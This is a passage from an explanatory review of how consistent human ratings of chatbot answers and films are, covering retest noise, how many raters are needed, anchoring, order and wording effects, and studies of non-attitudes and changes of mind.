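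Very few published studies have asked people to judge model outputs twice, and those studies are small. The available data are the repeated translation scores and audio-description ratings mentioned earlier, some repeated ratings in PRISM and PRISM-X, and experiments with repeated moral choices. A noise rate of 0.2 is a rough estimate from ten people judging one kind of answer, and developers shouldn't assume it holds for their own data.

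### Evidence from film ratings

Larger retests exist for films, because companies that recommend films have long depended on customer ratings. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) uses a 2011 survey in which 306 users of the German site Moviepilot rated films they had already rated there. These users gave 6,299 new ratings on the site's scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

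Said and Bellogín used the repeated ratings to estimate the "magic barrier", the average size of the random error in people's ratings. No prediction method can have a smaller error on new ratings. Suppose a user's settled opinion of a film is a 7, but the recorded rating is equally likely to be a 6 or an 8. A system that correctly predicts 7 will still be wrong by one point every time. If a system appears to do better than the magic barrier on old data, it has probably learned the random errors in those ratings.

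Their method probably puts the barrier too low. For a film rated 7 and then 8, it averages the two squared deviations from the mean of 7.5, which gives a variance of 0.25. The standard correction for two ratings doubles this to 0.5, because a mean calculated from those ratings is usually closer to them than the user's settled opinion is. This would raise the barrier by about 40 percent. On the other hand, the original ratings could be years old, so the method also counts real changes of taste as error.

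In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), participants rated the same film trailers in five trials. Their ratings varied around a central value, enough to change which of three simple prediction methods looked best. The method that always predicted a person's first rating could rank first or last, depending on the trial.

Jasberg and Sizov then applied their estimates of rating noise to the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict customers' film ratings. They calculated that the third and fourth places would swap in about a quarter of repeated evaluations, and that the order of places nine to twelve was little better than chance, even with 2.8 million test ratings. They probably overestimated the effect of noise, because they treated the errors of competing systems as independent. The systems were tested on the same ratings, so a careless rating tends to count against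 both systems in a comparison and affects their order less than independent errors would.

A patent application from the Spanish company Telefónica, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), reports that ratings near the middle of the scale are typically less consistent than extreme ones. This fits the pattern of strong and slight preferences in the chatbot retest. Part of the difference may come from the scale itself, since a 5 out of 5 can only move down while a 3 can move either way.

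Amatriain and colleagues proposed asking users to rate some films again. If the two scores are far apart, their method deletes the original. If they are fairly close, it keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale, which has less influence on recommendations. This improved the predictions of standard recommendation methods. Asking again about extreme ratings helped more than asking about middling ones, even though people repeat extreme ratings more reliably, probably because a mistaken 5 distorts predictions more than a mistaken 3. Chatbot developers might likewise gain more from rechecking confident judgments than doubtful ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

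People usually rate a film from memory, sometimes long after watching it, whereas they rate a chatbot's answer while it is on the screen. Forgetting the film may account for some of the inconsistency on Moviepilot. It explains less of the inconsistency in the trailer experiment, where participants rated short clips.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Most studies of human feedback measure inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different people's scores match. Agreement between people depends partly on differences in their knowledge and taste, whereas a retest compares people only with themselves, so the two measures can give similar figures for different reasons. For example, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that annotators matched domain experts about 70 percent of the time, close to the 68 percent in the chatbot retest.

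*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measured both kinds of agreement on the same task. Eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two answers in reverse order. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted like kappa.

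| Similarity rated | Same score on repeat | Within one point on repeat | Two raters within one point | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.606 |

Annotators never moved more than one point from their own earlier score, but two different annotators differed by more than one point in roughly a fifth of comparisons. Scores for meaning had the most exact repeats but the least agreement between annotators. Each annotator may have had a stable but personal idea of when two texts mean the same thing. They may also have remembered their earlier scores, since the repeats came within the same session. These ratings concern similarity, not quality, and may be easier to repeat than preferences.

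Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with one another can show how much of their disagreement is random. Two people with identical opinions would agree only about as often as each repeats their own choices. If raters agree with themselves 70 percent of the time and with one another 68 percent of the time, most of their disagreement is random error, and extra judgments will help. If the first figure were 95 percent instead, most of the disagreement would reflect lasting differences between people, and asking the same people again would achieve little. The translators described earlier were closer to the second case, since they differed far more from one another than from their own earlier scores.

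### How many raters each output needs

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how agreement between raters changes with the number of raters. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two model responses, and made a spoken version of each response. Participants either read or listened to 20 pairs and rated each response on a slider like PRISM's. After exclusions, each response had about nine ratings in each format, from 94 people in total. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study doesn't measure self-consistency.

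For a single rater, the ICC was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for speech. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.738 and 0.806. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, those from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and those from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. Reliability was thus poor for one rater, moderate for the average of three or four, and good or nearly good for the average of about nine. The difference between text and speech could be due to chance.

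The Spearman–Brown formula describes this improvement. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.40, four raters have a reliability of (4 × 0.40) / (1 + 3 × 0.40) = 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73. The gains from adding raters shrink quickly, and ten raters reach only 0.87. With the text figure of 0.241, the formula predicts 0.49 for three raters, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine. A reliability of 0.90 would take 29 raters.

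These numbers don't carry over to other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 model responses, and their average had an ICC of 0.996. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 0.97 for one annotator, four times Broukhim and colleagues' figure for text. A value that high is possible only when the differences between responses are much larger than the annotators' errors. A developer should therefore estimate ρ on a small sample of the actual task before deciding how many raters to hire.

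Suppose a developer can pay for 4,000 ratings and a single rater has a reliability of 0.40. The developer could collect one rating for each of 4,000 outputs, or ratings from four people for each of 1,000. Using four raters is better for judging individual outputs, such as when choosing which to delete or building a test set, because each output's score is more reliable. It also shows where people disagree.

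For learning a general pattern, rating more outputs is usually better than collecting more ratings of each one. When a developer estimates the average quality of a model's answers, four ratings for each of 1,000 outputs give a typical error about 50 percent larger than one rating for each of 4,000. The extra raters reduce the error in each score, but the smaller sample contains fewer different answers. Training a reward model is closer to estimating an average than to scoring individual outputs, because errors on similar outputs partly cancel out and new prompts add information. This argument assumes that extra outputs cost little and that raters' errors are independent.

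The developer can also vary the number of raters from pair to pair. Broukhim and colleagues had a language model rate the same responses as a panel of people. One person's ratings gave the same winner as the full panel's for 76 to 78 percent of prompts where the model's scores for the two responses were far apart, and for 49 to 52 percent where they were close. They suggest using two raters when the model's scores are far apart and three otherwise.

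Averages can be stable even when individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and used each half to estimate which ad placements people preferred. These estimates had a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975, which shows that another sample from the same raters would give nearly the same overall result. It doesn't show that any one person would repeat their choices.

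Even when average scores are reliable, the winner in each pair can be unreliable. The ICC covers differences between all the responses, including those to different prompts, while a pairwise choice depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose average scores have a reliability of 0.74, and the scores of the two responses to each prompt correlate at 0.5 because some prompts get good responses from every model. The gap between the two scores then has a reliability of (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. This may help explain why the readers and listeners in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the format also changed preferences on some prompts.

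The Spearman–Brown formula treats anything raters share as a real difference between outputs. In the same experiment, both readers and listeners rated longer responses higher. This shared preference raises the ICC even if length doesn't make a response better.

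## Anchors, order and wording

Raters may also agree because something on the screen shifts all their ratings in the same direction. If a page displays "Predicted rating: 4.5" beside an explanation of a tax rule, someone who would have given the explanation a 3 may give it a 3.5, and so may everyone else who sees the number. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a number or example on a later judgment.

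In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25 percent when the wheel showed 10 and 45 percent when it showed 65, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). The usual explanation is that people start from the number they see and adjust too little.

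A displayed number, a reference answer, the item the rater scored just before, or an earlier question on the same screen can anchor a rating.

### Displayed predictions

The best measurements of anchoring in ratings come from recommender systems, which often show users a predicted rating before asking for their own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, had users re-rate films while showing them a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating. Users tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Because they were rating films from memory, they may have relied on the number when they didn't remember a film well.

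Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ruled out that explanation by having people rate something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a comedy. Some read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others read 4.5, but the researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the low or high prediction before the episode gave average ratings of 2.78 and 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Those who saw it afterwards gave average ratings of 2.88 and 3.43. Since the timing made no detectable difference, the prediction probably affected how people chose a rating more than how they experienced the episode.

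Timing did matter in a test of factual estimates, such as the length of the Nile. In *Bias by Necessity*, a study of 289 people, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) found that a misleading number pulled estimates more strongly when it came before the background information than after it. People judge a chatbot's answer partly on facts and partly on taste, so it is unclear which result applies to ratings of those answers.

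Adomavicius and colleagues told another group that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The averages were then 2.83 and 3.08, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people follow a number less when they trust its source less. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the drop in the effect from 0.70 points to 0.25 could also be chance.

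Their other experiments used a working recommender system and shifted its predictions by known amounts. In one, 197 people rated television programmes shown with a prediction that was 1.5 points too high, 1.5 points too low, accurate or missing. Relative to the system's real predictions, ratings in the too-high and too-low groups differed by 0.52 points. Showing an accurate prediction had no visible effect compared with showing none. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to a prediction raised their ratings by an average of 0.35 points. The effect varied a great deal between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the displayed number.

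Anchoring can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts 4.5 for an item the user would have rated 3. If the prediction pulls the rating 35 percent of the way toward it, the user gives about 3.5. The system's apparent error falls from 1.5 points to 1, and the distorted rating then becomes data for the next prediction. A user's own forecast might also act as an anchor. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) tests how well members of the film site MovieLens predict their own ratings. To check for this effect, it examines films that members had already rated when they reported them as unseen and guessed their ratings.

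Chatbot developers sometimes ask people to review scores or labels that a model has suggested. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, expected this practice to spread and warned that annotators may rely too much on the suggestions. If they do, a developer who judges the model's accuracy by how often people agree with it will overestimate that accuracy.

### A reference answer worth 100 points

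Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested directly for anchoring in ratings of chatbot outputs in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They were responding to the magnitude estimation results described earlier, in which raters agreed more when they scored outputs against a reference. They suspected the reference might be anchoring everyone to the same number.

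Researchers trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations and recruited 77 crowd workers. Each worker read 50 conversations, with one response from each chatbot, and scored the responses for readability (whether they were fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether they fitted the conversation). Workers could use any numbers they liked.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. It independently varied whether workers saw a reference answer, taken from the original Reddit conversation with a score of 100 for both qualities, and whether they scored the two qualities on one screen or on separate screens.

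| Questions | Reference answer | Workers | Mean rating | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | no | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen | yes | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Separate screens | no | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| Separate screens | yes | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Workers who saw the reference gave scores closer to 100. Their scores were 14 points higher when both questions were on one screen and 8 points higher when the questions were on separate screens. On the shared screen, the difference was larger for readability (64.97 without the reference and 83.13 with it) than for coherence (52.89 without and 62.74 with).

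The reference raised agreement (ICC) for both qualities when both questions were on one screen. On separate screens, it slightly lowered the ICC for readability but greatly raised it for coherence, on which workers without a reference had barely agreed. The ICCs appear to describe each group's average rating, because one subgroup of seven has a value of −0.88, which is too low for a single rater's ICC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four extra workers would raise 0.74 only to about 0.78, so group size doesn't explain the increase to 0.921.

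It is harder to say whether the higher scores were wrong. The reference defines a worker's 60 as 60 percent as good as the Reddit reply, whereas without it the number has no defined meaning. Workers might have given higher scores because they had a clear unit and found many responses nearly as readable as the Reddit reply. A cleaner test would give the same reference a score of 50 for some workers and 100 for others, then check whether their scores differed by more or less than the factor of two that the instructions imply.

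Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. The groups were also small. Workers who had evaluated conversations before seemed more susceptible to the anchor when both questions shared a screen, but less so when the questions were on separate screens, and some of these comparisons involved only four or five people. The chatbots also predate ChatGPT, and their responses were often dull and generic. Raters might need a reference either more or less when judging the long, fluent answers of current models.

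Few experiments seem to have tested anchoring on people rating current chatbots' answers, as recent work has concentrated on AI judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a particular score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from below 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models by 0.03 to 0.71 points. It also mentioned the revision and the number of attempts, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

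### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

An anchor's effect on agreement depends on whether it is the same for every output. Suppose every output is shown with a reference score of 100, which moves each rating 35 percent of the way towards 100. Two raters who would have given a response 40 and 60 now give it 61 and 74, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13. But the gaps between good and bad responses shrink by the same proportion, so the ICC does not change.

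Anchors that differ from output to output can raise the ICC. In the earlier example, quality and raters' errors both typically varied by 10 points, which gave an ICC of 0.5. Suppose the developer now displays a number next to each output, the same for all raters. These numbers typically vary by 20 points and have nothing to do with quality. If the pull is again 35 percent,

score = 0.65 × rater's own judgment + 0.35 × displayed number

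The variance in the scores has three parts. Quality contributes 0.65² × 10² ≈ 42, the displayed numbers contribute 0.35² × 20² = 49, and the raters' errors contribute another 42. Since all raters saw the same numbers, the ICC counts the 49 as a real difference between outputs:

ICC = (42 + 49) / (42 + 49 + 42) ≈ 0.68

The second interface has a higher ICC than the first (0.68 versus 0.5), but quality explains only 32 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 50 percent for the first, so a developer who chose by ICC would pick the worse interface.

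Reference answers could have the same effect without varying numbers, because each prompt has its own reference. If workers gave higher scores to responses that resembled the Reddit reply, they would agree more, even when a different response was just as good. They might also agree more because the reference helped them understand what coherence meant, which would be a real improvement. Santhanam and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so their ICCs are consistent with both explanations.

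### The previous answer

A mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The opposite can also happen, if a rater who has just given a 2 stays close to 2 for the next answer. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence of both patterns across three datasets. They used autocorrelation, which measures how closely each score is related to the ones before it. When items come in random order, the quality of one doesn't predict the quality of the next, so any such relationship has to come from the rater.

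*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) reports that users of the rating websites MovieLens and WikiLens tended to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one. The evidence for anchoring is weaker because users choose what to rate next. Someone who rates a favourite director's films one after another will give a run of high scores without any anchoring.

An annotator who scored texts for subjectivity in an Estonian dataset described the contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the next texts lower. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests that such effects explain some of the disagreement between annotators, since each saw the texts in a different random order. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, likewise found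 that judgments of tweets as hateful or offensive changed with the order in which annotators saw the tweets.

Order can also affect choices between two answers, because people still read one of them first. This may be one reason NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second answer more often than the first.

### Earlier questions and the halo effect

A rater who likes how clearly a tax answer is written may also rate it as accurate without checking the figures. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking quality influences the scores for other qualities. Anchoring can produce the same pattern when the rater uses the score just entered for clarity as the starting point for accuracy. Reordering the questions would change which score acts as the anchor but would not remove the halo effect.

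A high correlation alone doesn't establish either effect, since clear answers may really be more accurate. Asking the same questions in different ways gives stronger evidence. When Novikova and colleagues collected ratings of naturalness and quality in separate tasks, the correlation between them disappeared.

AI judges' scores for different qualities can be more strongly correlated than people's. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a correlation of 0.979 between GPT-4's scores for the coherence and factual consistency of summaries when the model gave all its scores in one output. The correlation for human experts was 0.315. The paper attributes GPT-4's high correlation to anchoring, because the model generates each new score with the earlier ones already in its text.

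Kern and colleagues measured how the layout of questions affects annotators. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task, in which each person judged up to 50 tweets. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Version | Judged offensive | Judged hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
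| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout alone raised the share of hateful judgments by a quarter, from 26.8 to 33.5 percent. Annotators found the fewest problems when both questions were on one screen. That version also let them tick one label, both or neither, instead of answering a separate question about each, so the difference may come from the tick boxes as well as the shared screen.

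When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label more often in the first round. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators did worse work in the second round because they were tired. Changing the order of the questions about each tweet had much less effect in this study than in an earlier experiment they cite. In that experiment, annotators marked 46.6 percent of tweets as hateful when the question about hate came first and 39.3 percent when it came second.

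Kern and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of the five sets of labels to recognize offensive language. On new tweets, the four classifiers trained on the multi-screen versions agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the one trained on the single-screen version (0.68 to 0.75). The experiment shows that layout matters, but it can't show which layout is best because nobody knows which labels are correct.

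### How the question is worded

A question's wording can also change the answers. Survey researchers have found that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although the questions mean the same in practice. Kern and colleagues cite evidence that such changes affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. If so, "Does the answer give the right filing deadline?" should be less sensitive to wording than "Is the tone appropriate?"

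Wording can change people's judgments even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people chose a policy over a gamble when told it would save 200 of 600 lives, but most chose the gamble when told the policy would let 400 die. A developer might similarly get different scores by asking how helpful an answer was than by asking how much it left out. If the wording changes halfway through a project, a rise in the average score may have nothing to do with the model. Keeping the wording fixed makes scores comparable over time, but it also preserves any bias the wording introduces. The developer can measure how much the wording matters by randomly assigning half the raters to each of two versions of the question.

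### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to avoid an unwanted anchor is to hide it. PRISM hid the numbers on its slider for this reason. Without the numbers, raters have a harder time applying their own scale consistently, because they can't look back and see that a similar answer got a 70. Hiding a model's suggested score also means losing the time the suggestion would have saved.

In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays of predicted ratings distorted people's own ratings less than numerical ones, though no design removed the distortion completely. Part of the distortion occurred because the prediction was on the same kind of scale as the rating.

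Warning raters about anchors is easy, but anchoring persists in people who know about it, in experts and in people with an incentive to be accurate. Warnings gave mixed results when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried them on GPT-4.1. On one summary, the anchor lowered the score by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. When the model classified marketing messages without a warning, seeing wrong earlier labels reduced its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With a warning, its accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not it saw the wrong labels.

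Developers can also try to subtract the anchor's effect from ratings afterwards, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes. To do this, they need a record of what each person saw. Subtracting the average effect of 0.35 points per point would also be wrong for many individuals, because people differed widely in the joke experiment.

Showing each rater the items in a different random order reduces the previous item's influence on average ratings. Suppose a good answer gains 6 points whenever it follows a terrible one. If all raters see the two in that sequence, the average will be 6 points too high however many raters there are. With different orders, some raters score the answer too high and others too low, so the error in the average shrinks as the number of raters grows. Randomization also lowers agreement, because the varying sequences add to the differences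 between raters, so a fixed order would produce a higher ICC even though the ratings would be less accurate. When each answer has only one rater, randomization can't correct that answer's score, because there are no other ratings to average it with, but a reward model trained on many answers would still benefit.

Putting each question on its own screen hides the score for one quality while the rater scores the next. In the experiment by Santhanam and colleagues, scores were pulled less towards 100 with separate screens, and the task took no longer. But agreement on coherence collapsed when workers had neither a reference nor the other question on the same screen. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, separating the questions meant up to 100 screens per person instead of 50. A stricter method is to ask about the second quality in a later round, as in the similarity ratings for *Revisiting LLM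 Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Each round required 270 judgments of the main pairs, and the second-round ratings could still depend on what annotators remembered from the first.

Developers deliberately create anchors with example answers. A guideline might present one tax answer as a 2 and another as a 4, so that strict and lenient raters start from the same points. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help people calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. But examples take time to read. In the 2020 experiment, adding a reference answer raised workers' average time from 55 to 66 minutes when both questions shared a screen, and from 51 to 55 minutes when the questions were on separate screens.

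The larger risk is that raters learn to reward the wrong feature of an example. If the answer presented as a 4 is long and uses bullet points, raters may give higher scores to later answers that are long and use bullet points. Showing examples in several styles at each level of quality makes this less likely. A developer can check for the problem by giving randomly assigned groups of raters different examples of the same quality and comparing their scores for the same outputs. For tasks with a verifiable result, such as code that can be tested, the developer can also check whether the examples make scores match the results more closely or only make raters agree more with each other.

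## What inconsistent ratings mean: error, no opinion or a change of mind

Suppose a user gives a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule 50 out of 100 on Monday and 100 on Friday, with no anchor on the screen either time. A retest shows the 50-point gap but not its cause. The cause matters because it determines whether the developer should use the average, the later score or neither. There are at least five possible explanations:

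| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The user skimmed the answer or never moved the slider | The user also misses obvious faults, and the gap shrinks when they read carefully |
| Non-attitude | The user had no opinion but gave a score because the form asked for one | The user picks "no opinion" when the form offers it, and their scores scatter however carefully they read |
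| Constructed preference | The user judged by whatever came to mind, such as length on Monday and accuracy on Friday | Scores move predictably when the question draws attention to one quality |
| Different reading of the question | The user took "good" to mean "friendly" on Monday and "correct" on Friday | Scores agree once the question defines the word |
| Change of view | The user learned more about tax during the week | A third score stays near 100, and the user can say what changed |

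Two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A third score helps to identify a lasting change of view, but distinguishing the other four explanations usually requires changing the question or asking the user about the inconsistency.

### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Survey researchers have studied inconsistent answers since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. People give answers without real opinions behind them, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Non-attitudes also don't predict what people do or how they answer related questions.

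Someone with a constructed preference has relevant views but forms an overall verdict only when the question comes up, based on whatever stands out at that moment. A user who has just struggled through a long tax form may prefer a short explanation that day and a thorough one the next. Both verdicts are sincere, and each reflects something the user cares about. In some experiments, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating.

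Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbot ratings, sorting responses into four kinds along a rough spectrum. They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences. For measurement artifacts, which include careless ratings and misuse of the scale, they recommend a better interface or better screening of raters. They consider only genuine preferences, including those that are not yet firm, suitable for training as they stand. The scheme has no separate category for raters who have changed their minds.

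### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

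The PRISM figure of a fifth includes pairs in which people may not have contradicted themselves. The researchers matched pairs by prompt, and PRISM participants usually scored several different answers to each prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the participant may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs with equally similar prompts, it was 54.9 percent.

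For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers then judged which category each case belonged to:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
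| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but not yet firm | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could explain ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same ordinary greeting. But the neutral reply about West could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

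The researchers selected only cases with large differences, so the percentages describe only those cases. The table would look the same if the same participants had scored 1,000 other repeated answers consistently, so it can't show that 57 percent of ratings, or even of repeated ratings, are non-attitudes.

The categories also depend partly on what each conversation was about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or tasks were. This pattern largely follows from the method, because Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible, yet they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that they can't observe what participants were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

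Some of the repeated scores may have been given at the same time. Kirk and colleagues report that, after the opening prompt, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at each turn. If both answers to "Thank you" were identical, a participant would have scored the same text twice on one screen, and might have scored one higher because they thought they had to pick a winner. Many of the pairs of scores could have come from such a screen, though the three scores for the greeting can't all have come from one.

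Inattention may also explain more than the four cases labelled as artifacts. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50. Participants couldn't see the numbers, so they would rarely have hit the exact midpoint on purpose. If the marker started in the middle, some of these scores may come from sliders that nobody moved. That could explain the 50 for the greeting, but not the 10 and the 100.

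### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. In four pairs, they expected people to rate one request as more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. About 106 of the 240 differences they counted as inconsistent went in the expected direction. Those annotators had probably noticed a real difference between the requests, so the inconsistency rate of 35.7 percent overstates the problem.

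The other three pairs test wording more directly, because the researchers judged that both versions made the same request. Ratings differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5 percent of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in another 16.7 percent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such large gaps as signs of constructed preferences, in which people respond to alarming words instead of the underlying request.

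The averages support this interpretation for only one of the pairs. The first reactor request averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the wording seems to have moved many people in the same direction. But annotators may have read these requests differently, because the second mentions maximizing power output, which a layperson could take for an ordinary engineering goal. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22 percent of annotators gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart. These differences must have largely cancelled out, as random error would.

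To measure the effect of wording, researchers would also need to know how much the ratings change when the wording stays the same. The professional translators described earlier differed from their own scores by up to 14 points on average without any rewording. Untrained people judging nuclear engineering could well differ by more.

For the four pairs with an expected order, annotators reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9 percent of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these reversals as non-attitudes but acknowledge that confusion about the scale could also produce them.

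### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms requests to themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

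A value near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the other half, and across annotators the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive as well as adding random noise.

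However, this measure compares ratings of different requests rather than repeated ratings of the same request. The upper limit of the scale alone could produce the correlation. Suppose ten requests deserve scores of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the last five belong to one theme. A lenient rater gives exactly these scores. The variance is 250 within the theme and about 1,222 overall, so the inconsistency is 0.20. A strict rater would add 40 points to every score, but the scale stops at 100, so all five requests in the theme get 100, and both the variance within the theme and the inconsistency are 0. The strict rater therefore looks more consistent, even though both raters would repeat their own scores exactly.

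This effect occurs only if the requests with themes are more harmful than the rest. That is plausible, because the language models left a request without a theme if none applied. It is unknown whether the effect is large enough to explain a 13-point gap. A retest with identical requests would show whether strict raters really are more consistent.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. They simulated panels of five people and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed with only the less consistent half. The more consistent half also gave higher ratings, so the verdict on some requests near the cut-off would change to "harmful"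 even if the removed ratings were sincere. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts, but these results don't show that the new verdicts are more accurate.

The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that would help a developer screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between annotators, so it may depend more on the subject than on the person. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model.

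### Changes of mind about kidney patients

Removing inconsistent ratings would be a mistake if people had good reasons to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by asking people to make the same moral choices repeatedly, about hypothetical kidney patients rather than model outputs. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and decided who in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including years of life gained, dependants and past crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart.

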